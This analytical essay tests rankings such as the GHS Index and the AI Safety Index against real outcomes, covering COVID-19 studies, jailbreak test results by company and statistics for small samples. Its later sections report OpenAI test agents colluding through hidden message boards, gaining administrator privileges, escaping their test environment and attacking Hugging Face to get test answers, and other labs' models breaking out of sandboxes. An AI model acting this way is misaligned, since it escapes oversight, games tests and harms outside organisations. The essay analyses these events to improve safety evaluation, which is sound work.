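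That is the strongest evidence in the index's favour, but it has weaknesses. The researchers could not repeat the result with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. And the parts of the index closest to pandemic planning were less strongly correlated with the death ratio than the general ones. The correlation was −0.60 for government effectiveness, −0.27 for emergency planning and −0.03 for emergency response operations.

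The study's research team also included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's publishers. According to the GHS Index website, the study showed that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones, but a correlation of −0.39 is too weak to support that claim.

Two other studies disagree with it in different ways. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from the same source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, for 177 countries up to September 2021. It separated the chance of catching the virus from the chance of dying of it, and adjusted for more conditions, including altitude, obesity and smoking. Preparedness scores had no meaningful link with either outcome, but higher trust was linked to fewer infections. The researchers estimated that if every country had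 at least Denmark's level of trust between people, and if the link were causal, there might have been 40 per cent fewer infections worldwide.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the modelling. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, so much of the overall link reflected differences in wealth.

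The result also depends on when the check is made. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the main EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between index score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

| Study | Countries | Outcome | How higher-scoring countries did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey and colleagues | 36 OECD members | Cases, deaths, tests and recoveries to May 2020 | Worse |
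| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Reported deaths to July 2020 | Worse, but no link after allowing for age and other conditions |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Estimated infections and fatality rates to September 2021 | No meaningful link |
| Goldschmidt | Main EU countries and the UK | Death rates at several dates | Worse, then no link, then better |
| Ledesma and colleagues (2023) | 183 | Estimated excess deaths in 2020–21, adjusted for age | Better |
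| Jang and colleagues | 59 | Excess deaths in 2020–24, from national records | Better in 2020–21, but little link among similar economies |

If the GHS Index's makers had named an outcome to test it against in October 2019, they would probably have chosen something like age-adjusted deaths over the whole emergency. The results from May 2020 would have come too early to judge the index, and it would have passed a weak test in 2023. It might still have predicted deaths no better than income per person. On the evidence so far, the index gives some indication of a country's general capacity, but very little of whether the country ranked second will do better than the one ranked twelfth.

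The index's finding that no country was fully prepared held up better than its ranking. Readers who took that warning seriously would have learned more from it than from knowing which country came first.

### Harm that a country causes abroad

A ranking can also predict one outcome well while readers assume it covers another. Most SDG indicators describe conditions inside a country. If a rich country closes its steelworks and imports the same steel instead, its emissions, air pollution and steelworking accidents fall, so its score rises. The emissions and accidents then happen abroad, and there may be more of both.

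This helps explain why countries with high overall scores on the SDG Index tend to do badly on responsible consumption. SDSN has responded by counting some of this harm in the main index and by publishing a separate International Spillover Index, which covers countries' effects on others through trade, financial secrecy, tax havens and arms exports. Rich countries tend to do much worse on it than on the main index.

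The spillover indicators inside the main index can't change the ranking much, because a country that scores 0 instead of 100 on one of the ten indicators in a Goal loses only about 0.6 points. The separate spillover index is therefore the better response. Readers can use the main index to see how well people live in top-ranked Finland and the spillover score to see what Finnish consumption does to other countries, while a merged score would show them neither.

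Most spillover indicators are also expressed per person. They show a country's conduct relative to its size, so a small country can have a terrible score and cause little of the world's total harm. AI scorecards have the same gap between conduct and total harm, and theirs can be much larger.

### A company's practices and the risk it creates

The AI Safety Index grades what companies do about risk. The risk a company creates also depends on how dangerous its models are. In the simplest calculation, expected harm is the chance that a company's precautions fail multiplied by the damage if they do.

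| | Chance of failure | Size of the hazard | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company, very capable model | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Careless company, weaker model | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

In this invented example, the careful company is a tenth as likely to fail as the careless one but creates ten times the risk. It would have to cut its chance of failure to 0.1 per cent to match the careless company's risk. A scorecard of practices would rightly rank it first, but a reader who took that to mean it was the least dangerous would be wrong.

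The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade in July 2026. The same report describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run. Mistral, which came last, may have much weaker precautions but also much less dangerous models. Nobody has measured either company's chance of failure, so nobody knows which creates more risk.

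Anthropic could fairly object that a grade should cover what a company controls, and that marking a company down for having capable models would punish good research. To avoid this, the scorecard could keep the practice grade separate and list beside it the results of dangerous-capability tests on the company's strongest model, even if only its own staff use that model. Readers could then see that a C+ should worry them more for a company with a very dangerous model than for one without.

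### The AI Safety Index and break-in tests

Testing whether outsiders can get past each company's safeguards gives a partial check on the grades. FAR.AI did this in the week of 13 July 2026 for four companies that also appear in the AI Safety Index. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by an experienced specialist on each model (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The attacks sought help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of those fields.

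| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Model tested by FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, specialist | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

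The index and the break-in tests rank OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. In the index, Google DeepMind is 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 ahead of xAI. In the break-in tests it is much closer to xAI, because getting past OpenAI's safeguards would cost at least 50 times as much as getting past Google's. The index's current harms domain should reflect this best, but it gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind both a C.

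The matching order is also not strong evidence that the index works. If the test results were unrelated to the grades, the four companies would still fall into this order, with the top two tied, one time in 12.

The dates don't quite match either. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month. A comparison with the companies' previous models is fairer, and the result still holds. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Like Grok 4.5, Grok 4.3 was vulnerable. Grok 4.5 had closed the ten gaps that the specialist found in biology, but it had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search.

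FAR.AI's zeros also call for some caution. If random attacks succeed less often than about three times in 1,000, a test of 1,000 can easily find none. The automated graders also missed 24 per cent of the successes that people found in a sample. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that actually worked on 90 per cent of requests would register at about 69 per cent and not count as universal. FAR.AI checked the error rates by model and concluded that the errors do not change the comparison between companies, which is plausible when the counts being compared are hundreds and zero. The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result a floor, since a model that passes may still be insecure.

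OpenAI also did better than Google in Gray Swan's results from November. Gray Swan's attacks got chemical-weapons help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4 per cent of attempts and from Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7 per cent. For biological weapons the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent. Both companies had replaced their models since July, so these figures can't confirm a grade from that month, but they suggest that OpenAI's advantage in this area was not limited to one release.

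The advantage also shrinks when attackers persist. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 attempts at the biological rates would succeed at least once 45 per cent of the time against Astra and 72 per cent against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn and companies can ban them, but a single-attempt rate makes both models look safer than they would be against someone who keeps trying.

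The public's risk from misuse may depend more on the model with the weakest safeguards than on the average company. Someone Claude refuses can go to Grok. Raising Anthropic's grade from C+ to B would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker, while fixing xAI's safeguards might do a lot. A ranking cannot show this because it scores each company separately.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

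The AI Safety Index reported in July 2026 that OpenAI narrowly led the risk assessment domain because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. That month, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The intrusion came about five weeks after evidence collection for the index had ended.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
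|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate cybersecurity tests start leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a store for software packages |
| 3 June | The AI Safety Index stops collecting evidence |
| Mid-June | Agents pool answers on an obscure public wiki in Germany |
| 4 July | Changes made by agents cause an outage, and OpenAI finds that they have gained administrator privileges |
| Days later | Agents build a new message board, reach the internet and attack Hugging Face |

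OpenAI's technical report on the incident covers the events of May and early July, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes the wiki. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the messages seem to have begun when a model tried to ask other models for a file it needed, which researchers had failed to provide. After the outage, OpenAI revoked the agents' privileges and fixed the system, but the agents found another way in. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond the test, but carried on.

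OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the newsletter, the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

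One event can show that a failure is possible. Before July, a company could have argued that agents in a sealed test environment had no way to harm anyone outside it, but the attack showed that they can. The risk assessment domain also leaves out the risk created by testing itself. OpenAI had earned its lead partly by running many tests, and this attack began in its tests. A company that never tests its models for hacking ability can't have this kind of break-in, but it may well release a dangerous model without knowing.

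The written advice in the index was more useful than the grade. The institute had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them broadly within the company. This was not a prediction of the attack, which happened during testing, but it addressed the right weakness, which was what powerful models might do inside the company.

A single incident can't show that the ranking was wrong. Suppose a careful company has a 5 per cent chance of such an incident each year, a careless one has a 20 per cent chance, and a reader is 80 per cent sure that OpenAI is careful. Among 100 companies, 80 careful and 20 careless, each group would have four incidents a year on average. After an incident, the reader should therefore be 50 per cent sure that OpenAI is careful. Different assumptions would give a different figure.

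Comparing companies by their known incidents would be even worse, because a company that hasn't searched its records has nothing to report. After the attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that several of its models had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly sealed environments. Meta then found the same. All three companies are in the top four of the index, so a naive comparison would suggest that better grades lead to more break-ins. The early COVID-19 studies had much the same flaw, because they compared countries that counted most of their deaths with countries that counted few of them.

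### What nine companies can prove

Even with perfect records of harm, nine companies would be a very small sample. The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For nine companies it is

1 − (*sum of squared differences in rank*) / 120

With nine companies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at 5 per cent, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong, in either direction, less than one time in 20. The squared differences in rank can therefore add up to no more than 36. Suppose the index ordered the companies perfectly by actual harm, except that two companies five places apart had swapped positions. Each would be five places out, so the squared differences would add up to 50 and the correlation would be 0.58, which is too low to be significant.

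| Subjects | Correlation needed at 5 per cent |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not even a perfect match is enough |
| 9 | About 0.70 |
| 36 | About 0.33 |
| 183 | About 0.15 |

A useful index could easily fail to show a statistically significant correlation with harm. If the true correlation between grades and harm were 0.5, which would be impressive by the standards of the GHS Index, a study of nine companies would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take about 29 companies. Pooling several editions of the index doesn't solve the problem, because the same companies appear in each one and their grades change slowly.

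Catastrophes are the outcome that matters most, but if none occur, as one hopes, all the companies tie and the ranking can't be checked against them. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nine companies go ten years without a catastrophe, that makes 90 company-years, but the true rate could still be as high as about three in 90, or one every 30 company-years. At that rate, the nine companies together would have a catastrophe roughly every three years.

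### Evidence that builds up faster

Near misses are the most obvious substitute because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The messages in May, the wiki in June and the outage on 4 July were all warnings of the attack on Hugging Face. Clark reports that the agents' activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it, so the company probably acted on that warning, but it did not stop the agents from communicating elsewhere.

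Scorecards should score how a company handled each near miss, since simply counting them would reward companies for not looking. In OpenAI's case, the agents had been exchanging messages for about two months before the outage revealed their administrator privileges, and the first fix lasted only days. The time to detection and whether the fix held are better measures of the company's control over its agents than the number of incidents.

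Incident reports also need a denominator. Suppose one company reports six incidents in 3 million agent runs and another reports two in 200,000. The first company's rate is two per million runs, and the second's is ten. Companies rarely publish how many runs they do, so scorecard makers should ask for that figure along with the incidents. OpenAI has said that it is working on rules for when and how it will share such cases. Until regulators or outside investigators can check what a company leaves out, its count remains a self-report. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a useful model. They published their findings with a note that, except where stated, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, although OpenAI still decided whether to give them access.

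Independent break-in tests don't depend on a company admitting anything, and testers can repeat them for every release, but they cover only part of the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in the week of 13 July, the last day of the period that Wijk and colleagues examined. Defending a public model against attackers seeking forbidden help is a different problem from stopping an agent escaping from an internal test, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that researchers also lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and has an interest in easier reporting, but a scorecard could readily check whether each company has a reporting channel and promises not to punish people who use it.

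Forecasts let scorecard makers test their judgement before anything terrible happens. With each edition, they could publish the probability that each company will, for example, lose control of an agent within a year in a way that affects an outside organisation. After a year, they can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

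Suppose the makers forecast a 10 per cent chance of an incident at each of the three best-graded companies and a 40 per cent chance at each of the other six. Incidents then occur at two of the top three and one of the others. The average squared error of the forecasts is 0.31, where lower is better. Ignoring the grades and giving all nine companies the same one-in-three chance would have scored 0.22, so in this case the grades made the forecasts worse.

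Nine forecasts from one year, like nine ranks, would be too few to prove much. But if the makers answered eight questions about each company twice a year, they would have 144 forecasts to check every year, though not all would be independent. Some should cover results that outsiders produce, such as the next round of break-in tests, so that a company can't improve its record by staying quiet. The makers should publish the forecasts with the grades, before anyone knows the answers.
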